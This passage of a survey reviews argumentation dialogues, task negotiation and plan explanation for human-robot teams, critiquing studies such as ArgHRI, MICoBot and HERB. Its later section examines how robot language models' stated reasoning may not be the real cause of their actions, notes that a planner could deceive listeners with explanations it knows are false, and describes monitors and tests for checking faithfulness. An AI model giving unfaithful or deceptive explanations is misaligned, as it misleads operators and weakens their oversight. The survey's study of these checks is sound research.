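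Negotiation differs from both because the parties don't have to give reasons. Black and Sklar, in *Computational argumentation to support multi-party human-robot interaction*, compare it to haggling over a price, where each side makes offers but can't explain them. If the robot only offers to map two fewer rooms, the operator doesn't learn that its battery is nearly flat.

One dispute can involve several of these types. Deliberation about the route may require persuasion about whether corridor A is passable, and the robot may need to ask the operator what he saw. *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems* (Sklar and Azhar, 2015) describes how a robot can hold several such dialogues at once while keeping its beliefs consistent.

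### How ArgHRI picks a dialogue

ArgHRI, the software that runs Azhar and Sklar's robot, implements information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion dialogues. The robot may believe a given statement, believe it is false, or have no view on it. It attributes one of the same three positions to the human, and the two together determine which dialogue it can start.

| | Robot thinks the human believes b | Robot thinks the human believes b is false | Robot thinks the human has no view |
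|---|---|---|---|
| Robot believes b | No dialogue | Persuasion | Information-seeking |
| Robot believes b is false | Persuasion | No dialogue | Information-seeking |
| Robot has no view | Information-seeking | Information-seeking | Inquiry |

Let b be "corridor A is blocked". Before the robot enters the corridor, it has no belief about b, but it assumes from the operator's order that he thinks the corridor is clear, so it can ask him what he knows. Once the range sensor detects the surface, the robot believes b and still thinks the operator believes the opposite, which the table lists as a case for persuasion. Suppose they then agree that the surface is a plastic sheet, but neither knows whether the floor behind it is intact. That calls for an inquiry, in which the robot might push the edge of the sheet aside while the operator watches the camera image.

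The table depends on the robot's model of the human. If the robot wrongly thinks that the operator already knows about the obstruction, it will conclude that they agree and say nothing. The three positions also don't capture degrees of confidence. A robot that gives "blocked" a probability of 0.7 will try to persuade the operator if the designer counts 0.7 as belief, but will ask the operator a question if the designer counts it as having no view. With a moderately reliable sensor, asking seems the better default.

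ArgHRI has no deliberation dialogue, so it treats a choice of route as a belief about what the robot should do. If the operator prefers corridor A and the robot prefers corridor B, the robot starts a persuasion dialogue even when they agree on every fact about the building.

### How one argument attacks another

ArgHRI allows a party to assert only what it can support. An argument is a pair (S, c), where c is the conclusion and S, the support, contains the facts and rules from which c follows. In the usual terminology, one argument *rebuts* another if their conclusions contradict each other, and *undermines* it if the first argument's conclusion contradicts part of the second's support.

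Azhar and Sklar appear to have swapped these labels. They use "undermining" for a clash between two conclusions and "rebuttal" for a clash between a conclusion and a support. This doesn't affect their experiment, because the software can look for both kinds of conflict whatever they are called, but it could mislead a programmer who combines their definitions with rules from another paper.

The table shows four arguments about corridor A, with the labels used in the ordinary way.

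| Argument | Support | Conclusion | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A surface spans the corridor, and such a surface blocks it | The corridor is blocked | Rebuts Operator 1 |
| Operator 1 | The surface changed shape between two images, so it is a loose sheet that the robot can push aside | The corridor is not blocked | Rebuts Robot 1 |
| Robot 2 | The camera moved between the images, which made a rigid surface look different | The surface did not change shape | Undermines Operator 1 |
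| Operator 2 | The robot's log records no movement at that time | The camera did not move | Undermines Robot 2 |

Black and Sklar give two principles for deciding which arguments to accept. Nobody should accept two arguments that conflict. An argument under attack is acceptable only if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers.

At first, the only arguments are Robot 1 and Operator 1, which attack each other equally. In such a case, ArgTrust, the reasoning engine inside ArgHRI, can return "undecided" together with the conflicting evidence. The robot then adds Robot 2, which is accepted because nothing attacks it. Robot 2 defeats Operator 1, the only argument attacking Robot 1, so the corridor now counts as blocked. Then the operator produces the log. Operator 2 defeats Robot 2, and Robot 1 and Operator 1 are tied again.

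After four arguments, the parties are therefore still tied, as they were after two, although they now know that the camera stood still. To break the tie, they need some way to rank the arguments. The formal framework behind ArgTrust lets agents account for how much they trust each source. But how much they should trust a source depends on its track record, which they cannot work out by logic.

### The treasure hunt

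Azhar and Sklar tested ArgHRI in a game where a robot searches for objects in an arena of several rooms. The human stays outside and sees only a map and the robot's latest images. Moving, sensing and sending data all use the robot's energy, so it can't search everywhere. The team gains points for identifying treasures correctly and loses points for wrong guesses.

Sixty people took part, nearly all of them undergraduates, and about half had no experience with robots. Each played with two robots. Robot Mary carried out the human's orders. Robot Fiona had to discuss three decisions with the human before acting: which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether an image showed a treasure. Half the participants played with Mary first. Twenty-seven participants worked with physical robots, from an adjacent room, and 33 worked with simulated ones. All used the same screen interface.

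In one game, a participant wanted to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order, but the robot, Fiona, had planned 4, 5, 6 and 3. Fiona announced the conflict and let the participant agree, disagree or ask why. The participant asked why. Fiona replied that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed.

If the participant had chosen "disagree", Fiona would have followed the human's route. Azhar and Sklar justify this partly by pointing out that the law holds a human responsible for what a robot does. The human therefore had the final say on the route with both robots, so the experiment compared people making that decision with and without advice.

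The argument was also rather one-sided. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, notes that the restricted options made it easier for the robot to find the most appropriate argument. But they gave the participant no way to offer a reason. In corridor A, the operator could have chosen "disagree" but could not have explained that the surface was plastic.

The table compares the two robots. F measures the difference between them relative to the variation within the groups. Azhar and Sklar counted a difference as significant at the 1% level when F exceeded a threshold of about 6.6 to 6.9.

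| Measure | Fiona compared with Mary | F |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding on a route | Longer | 55.33 |
| Time from the first movement to the end of the game | Shorter | 24.25 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 |
| Game score | Higher | 15.02 |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.50 |
| Ease of collaboration | Easier | 18.47 |
| Understanding of the task | Better | 21.36 |
| Perceived success | No significant difference | 4.31 |
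| Effort of communicating | No significant difference | 0.71 |
| Mental demand | No significant difference | 0.18 |

Most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks. Azhar and Sklar were surprised that people did not find the discussions tiring. This is encouraging, given how quickly Fong's volunteers lost patience, but a short game with a few planned decisions tests patience less than an hour of unpredictable questions.

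The simulated robots took longer to finish and the physical ones travelled further. Azhar and Sklar attribute this to a poorly calibrated simulator and to the physical robot's noisy estimates of its own position. Fiona's advantage over Mary didn't depend significantly on whether the robot was simulated or physical. But Azhar and Sklar tested planning time and driving time separately, so their results don't show whether teams with Fiona needed less time overall.

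### Did sharing the decision cause the gain?

Azhar and Sklar conclude that argument-based dialogue can improve a team's performance. But Fiona also supplied information that Mary didn't. Fiona planned its own order of rooms with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. Participants working with Mary chose the order by looking at a map, without coordinates or distance estimates, and Mary used A* only to get from one room to the next.

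Anyone given a computed route is likely to travel a shorter distance and finish the drive sooner, whether or not they argue about it. The higher score may have the same cause, since a shorter route leaves more energy for searching. Discussing the images could also have raised the score, because Mary's partners judged them alone, but the analysis doesn't separate points due to better routes from points due to better guesses. People may also have planned better with Fiona simply because they had to look at their plan again.

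Testing a third robot could distinguish between these explanations. It would display its proposed route and the cost of each alternative, then obey the human without discussion. If teams did as well with this robot as with Fiona, the information would be enough to explain the gain, but if they did better with Fiona, the dialogue would have contributed.

Azhar and Sklar also misinterpreted the Shapiro–Wilk test, which they used to check whether their data followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). A p-value below 0.05 in this test is evidence against normality, but they took it to mean that the data were very probably normal. They therefore treated most of the planning times as normal even though these fail the test, and doubted that the distances were normal even though most of these pass. Analysis of variance, the method they used, tolerates moderate departures from normality in groups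 of about 30, so this mistake probably doesn't overturn the results.

They also seem to have treated repeated measurements as independent. Sixty people played two games each, which gave 120 results, and the reported 116 degrees of freedom would fit 120 separate people in four groups. An analysis that compared each person's two games would have 58. For the performance measures, the mistake may well have made the test too cautious, because comparing people with themselves removes the differences between good and bad players.

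The survey results are more doubtful. The trust comparison has 356 degrees of freedom, which implies 360 answers, or three from each person about each robot. Three related answers from one person are weaker evidence than answers from three people, so the F of 52.50 probably overstates the evidence. The direction of the results still seems credible. They give good reason to build robots that propose a better route and explain why it is better, but only weak reason to think the arguing itself helps.

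### Arguing about plans

Fiona defended its route with one comparison of total cost. But an operator often accepts most of a plan and objects to a single step, so the operator and the robot need a way to argue about parts of the plan.

*Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans* proposes that agents use argument to criticise proposed plans. The alternative it describes is for agents to merge all their relevant knowledge first, through an inquiry or deliberation dialogue, and then plan as if they were one agent until they have to consider preferences. Criticising a plan limits the discussion to the facts on which that plan depends, so agents in the damaged building would not have to discuss wings that nobody intends to enter, as they would if they merged everything.

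Belesiotis and colleagues developed a protocol for such discussions in 2010. As Azhar and Sklar summarise it, two agents discuss their proposals until persuasion has aligned their beliefs about planning and they reach agreement. A discussion of this kind about corridor A might go as follows:

1. The operator proposes that the robot go through corridor A, push the sheet aside and search the rear rooms.
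2. The robot objects to the second step. The sheet has to be loose, and the robot believes that rubble is holding down its lower edge.
3. The operator challenges this. The robot sends a close-up image, and he accepts the objection and withdraws the plan.
4. The robot proposes corridor B.
5. The operator objects that a stretcher team will be using corridor B for the next five minutes. The robot had not known this and accepts it.
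6. The robot proposes to wait five minutes and then take corridor B. The operator agrees.

Each objection concerns a condition that some step of the plan requires. The parties persuade each other about facts while deciding what to do. By the end, they agree about the rubble and the stretcher team without needing to discuss the rest of the building.

This works because both disagreements were about facts. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* addresses joint deliberation in which each agent has its own preferred outcome and may change it after receiving information from the others. Toniolo, Norman and Sycara (2011) consider partners who also have different norms, or rules about what each may do. If the operator's fire service forbids sending a robot past gas cylinders, pictures of a clear floor won't change his mind, and the robot needs to learn the rule. In Toniolo and colleagues' model,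 the partners therefore also tell each other their norms and existing plan commitments.

A real search would also involve more than two parties, which complicates the record of what they have agreed. Black and Sklar distinguish between the person addressed, others who are meant to hear, those known to overhear, and those who listen without the speaker's knowledge. If the robot tells the operator over an open channel that it will wait, it can't be sure that the stretcher team has heard and noted the promise, so the parties may hold different versions of the commitment stores. Obligations change too, because the operator may no longer have to answer the robot's question if a medic answers it first.

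### Negotiating who does each step

After a human and a robot agree on a plan, they still need to decide who will carry out each step. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a household robot system that negotiates this in spoken English. Either party can propose or refuse a division of the work.

MICoBot starts with a fixed list of steps and looks for the cheapest way to divide them. Yu and colleagues write the problem as maximising a sum of negative values, which is the same as minimising the total of these costs:

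`cost of a step for the robot = T_R`

`cost of a step for the human = α × T_H / p`

T_R is the time the robot is expected to need, and T_H is the time the human would need. α is how much more valuable the human's time is than the robot's, and p is the estimated probability that the human will agree to help. The team set α to 10 in the trials with people.

The robot's ability affects T_R, because a failed attempt counts as the maximum time allowed. Suppose the robot has one chance in five of fitting a lid, and needs 40 seconds if it succeeds, while a failure counts as 200 seconds. Its expected time is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 200 = 168 seconds. A person could fit the lid in 5 seconds. If p is 0.9, the human's weighted time is 10 × 5 / 0.9, or about 56 seconds, so the robot should ask. If p is only 0.25, the weighted time rises to 200 seconds and the robot should try alone. The two times are equal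 when p is about 0.3.

The formula alone can give the robot a step it cannot do because the person is reluctant to do it. In the example, the robot's cost is only 200 seconds even if it has no chance of fitting the lid, so it would get the step whenever p fell below 0.25.

Yu and colleagues estimated how long the robot would take by running each action about 100 times in a simulator and training a small neural network on the results. For the human, they asked a language model how long each step would take and added walking time at 1.4 metres per second. They acknowledge that this is a crude measure of effort. It ignores whether a person finds the work tiring or unpleasant.

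A language model also estimates p from the tone and content of the conversation. In one trial, the estimate dropped to 0.05 after the person refused twice. It rose to 0.8 after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors and the person accepted the next two requests. Even a "thank you" raised it. Across 33 estimates, the average error was 0.11. Yu and colleagues measured this error against the share of requests the person had already accepted during the trial, so the result is evidence that the system summarises past answers well, but not that it can predict the next one.

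The planner treats each of the human's requests as a constraint on the division of work. If he says the robot should pour, the planner considers only divisions in which the robot pours. If no feasible division satisfies every request, the planner drops the most recent request and the robot explains what it can't do.

In one trial, the robot asked a participant to open a package with scissors. He replied that there were no scissors on the table and suggested that the robot fetch them and open the package itself. The robot said that it could bring the scissors but not use them. The participant then offered to open the package if the robot brought the scissors, and both did their part. The negotiation succeeded because each offered to do something the other wanted, and because the robot gave a reason for refusing to open the package.

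### The MICoBot study

Eighteen people worked with a real mobile robot in a mock flat. They sat on a couch, where they could do their own work, and talked to the robot through a headset. There were three tasks, each done by six people. The tasks had five to eight steps, and the human had to do a minimum of one to four of them, depending on the task. Every participant worked once with MICoBot and once with a language model alone, which assigned the steps. The language model received the same description of the situation and a list of the robot's skills, but not the estimates of how well the robot performed them.

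| | MICoBot | Plain language model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and pouring out a package | 6 of 6 succeeded | 5 of 6 |
| Assembling a toy car | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Packing a gift box | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Success over all tasks | 78% | 28% |
| Share of steps done by the human | 40% | 18% |
| Human working time per trial | 94 s | 23 s |
| Requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
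| Requests accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

MICoBot clearly completed more tasks, but it used about four times as much of the human's time. The plain language model achieved 1.19 percentage points of success per second of human work, against 0.83 for MICoBot, mainly because of its successes with the package. A person who wants the gift packed will prefer MICoBot, but the study doesn't show that it saves labour.

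An earlier version of the paper, *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration*, reported overall success rates of 61% for MICoBot and 0% for the language model. The overall rates differ between versions only because of the package task, where MICoBot succeeded in half the trials and the language model in none in the earlier version. The gap between the systems is large in both versions, but with six people per task, a few trials can change the percentages a lot. Yu and colleagues tested the gap with Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent trials, but each participant contributed two.

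As with Fiona, it is hard to tell whether the dialogue or the additional information made the difference. In the gift-box task, the plain language model told the robot four times to put on the lid and twice to cut tape, though the robot could do neither. Accurate estimates of the robot's abilities would have prevented such errors even without negotiation.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence from simulations in which they removed one part of MICoBot at a time. They ran each version 80 times with simulated people who varied in mood and willingness to help.

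| Version | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51 |
| Without the estimate of willingness | 50 |
| Only the robot may start an exchange | 46 |
| Without grouping small steps into larger ones | 38 |
| Plain language model | 36 |
| Only the human may start an exchange | 4 |

The robot clearly needs to be able to ask for help. Letting the human start exchanges too added only five successes, which could be chance. The estimate of willingness added one, though the full system left the human slightly less of the work (25% of the steps, compared with 28%). Talking about larger units of work, such as "seal the box", helped more than either. People in the study by Scalise and colleagues likewise found instructions about groups less demanding than complete lists.

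The rise in acceptance from 55% to 86% could mean that dialogue helped or that people gave in to repeated requests, and the percentage doesn't distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues treat it as evidence that dialogue helps. The exchange about the scissors supports them, since the participant changed his mind after learning what the robot couldn't do. Still, an operator who refuses a request because he is treating a casualty should not have to refuse it again.

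Some failures arose because the conversation was about who would do each step, while the participant wanted to discuss something else. One participant noticed that the tissue paper in the gift box was squashed and asked the robot to lift the toy car while he straightened it. This step wasn't in the plan, and MICoBot doesn't support two parties working on a step together. The robot replied by asking for help with the lid and then said it couldn't wrap the ribbons. In corridor A, an operator who notices a casualty halfway through the search would need to change the plan itself, and would therefore also need the kind of dialogue about plans described above.

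### When the dialogue ends without agreement

Designers can guarantee that a dialogue ends without guaranteeing that the parties agree. Azhar and Sklar cite a formal proof that the rules for each of their dialogue types lead to termination. Under ArgHRI's rules, a dialogue terminates either when both parties accept the same statement or when they reach a stalemate, having used every available move without doing so.

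The four arguments about corridor A could end this way, since they left neither side ahead. If neither party has anything to add, the dialogue stops after at most twelve moves, with the robot still in front of the sheet.

Researchers can measure how often this happens. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) defines a *resolution rate*, the proportion of exchanges that resolve the conflict, and a *persuasion rate*, the proportion of resolved exchanges in which a given party's initial view prevails. One hypothesis it tests in simulation is that fewer conflicts are resolved as the human's confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) grows. A high persuasion rate doesn't show that the winner was right, since the machine's rate is always 100% in simulated exchanges where the human contributes nothing.

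Fiona's and MICoBot's designers decided beforehand what would happen when agreement failed, instead of leaving it to the dialogue. If a participant rejected Fiona's route, the robot drove the participant's route. If a participant twice refused a step that MICoBot's robot couldn't perform, the trial ended. This left one gift box unfinished.

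## Explaining a choice

When a participant in the treasure hunt asked Fiona why it preferred its route, the robot replied that the route cost less. That answer helps a person who has the same map and distances in mind as the robot. It would confuse an operator who thinks corridor A is open, because on his map the robot's detour is longer.

### What counts as an explanation

An *explanation* gives the listener the robot's reasons for a choice. The table compares an explanation with other messages the robot might send about the same plan.

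| Message | Example | It succeeds if the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a plan | "I am taking corridor B." | knows what the robot will do |
| Explanation | "I am taking corridor B because A is blocked." | understands why the robot chose this plan |
| Justification | "A surface spans corridor A from wall to wall, so A is blocked." | has good grounds to think the claim is correct |
| Attempt to persuade | "I could get stuck in A, so let us use B." | agrees to corridor B |

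A sentence can serve several purposes and succeed at one while failing at another. It may explain the robot's choice without persuading the operator that the choice was right. For example, the operator may understand that the robot chose corridor B because it believes corridor A is blocked, and still think the robot is wrong about A.

A justification can also be sound without explaining the choice. Suppose the robot's software always prefers the wider corridor, and the robot mentions the surface only when the operator asks. The surface is a good reason to avoid corridor A, but the robot avoided it because the other corridor was wider.

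### Correcting the listener's picture

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that a planner that explains a plan only in its own terms is giving a soliloquy. A person usually finds a plan strange because their model of the task differs from the planner's. A *model* here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. *Model reconciliation* means explaining a plan by correcting the listener's model until the plan makes sense to them.

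Let π be the robot's plan, M_R the robot's model and M_H the human's. C is the cost of a plan in a given model, and C* is the cost of the best plan in that model. An explanation is needed when

`C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R)   but   C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)`

The plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the human's. The robot then looks for the smallest set of corrections E for which

`C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)`

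Suppose a robot can take a 40-metre route by corridor A or a 70-metre route by corridor B, and it takes B. The operator's model differs from the robot's in two ways. He thinks corridor A is clear when it isn't, and that the battery is full when it is at 60%, which is enough for either route. The robot can correct one of these beliefs, both or neither.

| What the robot tells him | Route A in his model | Route B in his model | Is B now the best route? |
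|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 m | 70 m | No |
| The battery is at 60% | 40 m | 70 m | No |
| Corridor A is blocked | Impossible | 70 m | Yes |
| Both facts | Impossible | 70 m | Yes |

"Corridor A is blocked" is enough of an explanation, and the battery level adds nothing. If the robot had needed a full battery to push through an obstruction, its battery level might have been worth mentioning. So whether to include a fact depends on the plan and on what the listener already believes.

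The smallest explanation can stop working when the listener learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. It is enough to tell him that driving requires a tucked arm. But if he later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because he doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too and will expect a separate crouching action. A longer explanation also tells him that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then remains the best one in his eyes, whatever else he learns about the robot's model.

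The researchers tested both kinds of explanation on standard planning problems, four in each domain. They made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's model, so no people took part.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Corrections in the smallest explanation | Corrections in the smallest lasting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
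| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The robot could leave out most of what it knew in the first two domains, but nearly every difference mattered in Logistics. Finding the smallest set of differences can also take a long time, because n differences can combine in 2ⁿ ways. In one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An operator can't wait that long, so a robot in the field would probably need the approximate version of the search, which checks for signs that a plan is the best one without proving it.

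Two explanations with the same number of corrections may also differ in value to the listener. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough guide to an explanation's usefulness.

A more serious difficulty is that the method only moves the human's model towards the robot's. If the surface in corridor A really is a plastic sheet, "corridor A is blocked" still makes the detour look best, but the robot's model is the one that needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the human to reject a correction and negotiate, for instance to change the robot's model, but their algorithms don't cover that negotiation.

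### Finding the gap through questions

The robot also seldom knows the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the full model, written in the same planning language as its own, but acknowledge that in practice the robot would have to learn it. The robot's estimate of that model is a set of nested beliefs, any of which may be wrong.

In *DR-HAI*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) propose letting the person reveal the gap by asking questions. Their dialogue has four moves. The person can *query* a decision or any premise the robot has used, and the robot can *support* it with an argument. Either can *refute* the other's claims. Either can also *agree to disagree* when they have no further questions or arguments, and the dialogue ends when the person does so.

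The operator might ask why the robot is taking corridor B instead of corridor A. The robot answers that A is blocked and that B is the shortest route left. The operator objects that the surface in A is a loose sheet, and the robot replies that rubble is holding down the sheet's lower edge. The robot didn't need a model of the operator beforehand, because his objection showed that they disagreed about the sheet and not about the distances.

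Agreeing to disagree replaces the "accept" move of a persuasion dialogue because Vasileiou and colleagues want the person to understand the decision from the robot's point of view, even if he still thinks it is wrong. They prove that every dialogue ends and that every finished dialogue succeeds. "Success" means only that the decision would follow if the person added the robot's arguments to his picture of what the robot knows and dropped whatever conflicted with them. The proof does not show that a real person has understood the arguments.

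The first tests used computer-generated knowledge bases of 200 to 80,000 statements, with four levels of conflict between the two parties. They measured how much closer the listener's knowledge came to the explainer's, and compared the dialogue with a single explanation based on model reconciliation. The dialogue brought the two closer than the single explanation did in 46 of 48 cases, but it also passed on more statements, so some advantage was to be expected. In the largest case the dialogue took 155 moves, and an operator would have stopped asking long before that.

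They then ran an online study with 97 people. A home robot called Roomie had lost its internet connection, and the participants had to find out why. The complications included an outdated app, an expired licence and a low battery. One group received a single explanation, while the other could choose from four questions and stop whenever they liked.

| | Single explanation | Dialogue | Dialogue, more than one question asked |
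|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 37 |
| Comprehension, out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.56 | 3.73 |

The differences between the first two groups were statistically significant, but the score of 0.30 is strangely low. The test had four multiple-choice questions, and with four options each, someone guessing every answer would average 1. The single explanation may have misled people, the questions may have had an unusual format, or the figure may be a misprint.

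Even if the figure is right, the study has the same weakness as the Fiona and MICoBot studies. The people who had a dialogue also received more information, and the test covered that information. The last column is also weak evidence, since people who ask more questions may already be more attentive. The satisfaction scores do suggest that people liked being able to ask questions, although they had to use prepared ones.

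*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes another way to explain a robot's choice without knowing the human's model. The person asks why the robot didn't do something else, and the question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks "Why not corridor A?", the planner can look for a plan that uses A, then show him either that none exists or how it compares with the original plan.

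### Saying how and saying why

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that tells people how to act with one that tells them why it acts. In an online task, a person and the robot HERB had to carry a table out of a room and could turn it in either direction. Having HERB face the door was better because its forward sensor could then detect the exit, but the participants didn't know this. The researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly the other way, which made the worse option look closer.

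If HERB and its partner tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move, and HERB had to choose between insisting and giving way. It estimated each person's *adaptability*, the probability that they would switch after a disagreement, and, if it could give commands, their *compliance*, the probability that they would switch after being told to. The better way of carrying the table was worth 20 points and the other way 15. Each step of delay reduced a reward by a tenth, so the better way was worth 18 points after one step, 16.2 after two and 14.6 after three. HERB could gain by holding out briefly, but with a stubborn partner it did better to give way.

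The 151 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, watched videos of HERB and clicked buttons to turn the table. Each worked with one version of the robot.

| What HERB could do | Participants who switched to the better way | Trust compared with actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 60% | – |
| Actions and "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent |
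| Actions and "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent |

The command worked significantly better than either alternative. The difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that HERB's statement about itself did not retain people's trust, but their test doesn't establish this. It only failed to show that the ratings were equivalent, which could be because people lost trust or because there was too little data.

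In their comments, many participants doubted that HERB knew the best way. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another suspected that someone might have programmed the robot to oppose him. The researchers wondered whether "I think" sounded too hesitant, so they tried "I know the best way of doing the task" with 52 more people. This time 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust stayed about the same. Some participants still didn't believe HERB.

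These results are weak evidence against explaining, because HERB never gave a reason. It only implied that it had one by saying "I know the best way." In terms of model reconciliation, that sentence corrects nothing in the person's model of the task, because it leaves out that HERB can't detect the door when it faces the room. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing a sentence that gives this reason, and note that participants couldn't check HERB's claim.

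They contrast their result with a 2015 driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which people preferred messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them. Messages that only described what the car was doing led to poor driving. A driver can see the obstacle, whereas HERB's partner had to trust what the robot said.

Everyone followed HERB's command, but HERB's way was always the better one, so the study couldn't show what people would do when the robot was wrong. They didn't know the reason for the command, and might well have followed a bad one just as readily. For corridor A, a specific reason that the operator can check seems much safer than either sentence HERB used.

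### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A robot can give a reason that is specific, true and easy to check but isn't why it made the choice. In model reconciliation, the explanation and the plan come from the same model, and every correction the robot gives the listener has to agree with that model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this restriction could deceive the listener by giving explanations it "knows are not true".

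Robots driven by language models have no such built-in link. Many now run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selected the action. Written reasoning can improve a robot's performance without reflecting how the model chose the action.

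A direct test is to replace the written reasoning, keep the images the same, and see whether the action changes. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model incorrect reasoning in place of its own in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, its F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72% to 12%, so the text clearly influenced that model's decisions. F1 combines the share of the model's decisions that were right with the share of the right decisions that it found.

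But results differ between models. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that predicts when a model's reasoning is going wrong and steers it towards a better continuation. They applied it to Alpamayo 1.5, which drives cars, and DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm.

| | Alpamayo 1.5 | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning before steering | 76% | 69% (claims about whether it holds an object) |
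| Correct reasoning after steering | 90% | 90% (the same claims) |
| Effect on behaviour | 30% fewer collisions in difficult scenes | Task success largely unchanged |

In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, it planned to slow towards a stop. DeepThinkVLA, which controlled a robot arm, wrote that the arm was already holding some cream cheese when it was still reaching for it. Correcting this claim hardly changed the arm's next movements, so an operator who read the reasoning would have learned little about why the arm moved as it did.

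Written reasoning can also fail to match the action that follows it. Foutter and colleagues checked five links in a driving model's output, from the scene description through the justification to the planned path. Another language model judged whether each link was consistent, using about 20,000 scenes from Germany. On a sample of 100 outputs, its verdicts matched those of most human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

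| How the researchers trained the driving model | All five links consistent | Path consistent with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| On examples of human driving | 28% | 43% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 43% | 59% |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 61% | 71% |

Even the best version gave a justification that didn't fit its path in more than a quarter of scenes. The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. In one of them, the version rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The best version recognised the hazard and acted because of it in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two images. None of the models had trained on artificial images, so they may handle real hazards better than they handled these.

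A robot can improve the match between its plan and its actions while it is running. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that plans to pick up a can of soup but may grasp the cream cheese instead. The system generates several possible movements, simulates the result of each, and carries out the one that best matches the written plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. It makes the robot's stated plan a more reliable guide to what it will do, but doesn't show why the robot formed that plan.

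Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could compute its path directly from the images and separately produce text that happens to fit. Lin and colleagues' *decide-then-explain* method is close to this, since the model chooses its action first and writes the explanation afterwards. In driving and in handling objects, it outperformed models that reasoned first and models that wrote no reasoning. If this result holds up, designers will have a practical motive to build robots whose explanations can't have caused their actions. Such an explanation may still be accurate, but its position in the output gives the listener no reason to think so.

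### What a listener can check

An operator sees the robot's words, its camera images and its movements. Developers can also change what happens inside the model.

| Check | Who can make it | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reason with the camera image | Operator | The reason is false |
| Compare the reason with what the robot then does | Operator | The robot doesn't act on its stated reason |
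| Change the situation so that the reason no longer applies | Operator in a rehearsal | The reason made no difference to the choice |
| Replace the written reasoning and keep the images | Developer | The action doesn't depend on the text |

Developers can also test whether an action depends on the model's written reasoning in other ways. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the model act after only part of its reasoning and measures how far the action differs from the final one. If it hardly differs, the remaining steps probably contributed little. Other tests measure how much attention the part of the model that produces movements gives to the text, but *ARC* (2026) treats this as a diagnostic, not proof that the action depends on the text.

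The operator's most informative check is to change the situation. Suppose the robot says it took corridor B because a sheet was blocking corridor A. Before the mission, the operator can run the robot several times with the sheet in place and several times without it. If the robot takes B every time, the sheet didn't determine its choice. If it switches to A when the sheet is gone, the test supports the explanation, although something else that changed with the sheet, such as the light, could still be responsible. Asking the robot what it would have done is a poor substitute, because the answer is only more generated text.

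He can't take the sheet away during the mission, so whether he can check the robot's stated reason depends on how the robot chose its route. If a planner chose it from a map, he can delete "blocked" from a copy of the map and run the planner again. The route should shorten from 70 metres to 40. If a single model turns images directly into movements, he has no entry to delete, and he should trust its stated reason only as far as rehearsal showed such reasons to be reliable.

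## What decision authority is and how it can be assigned

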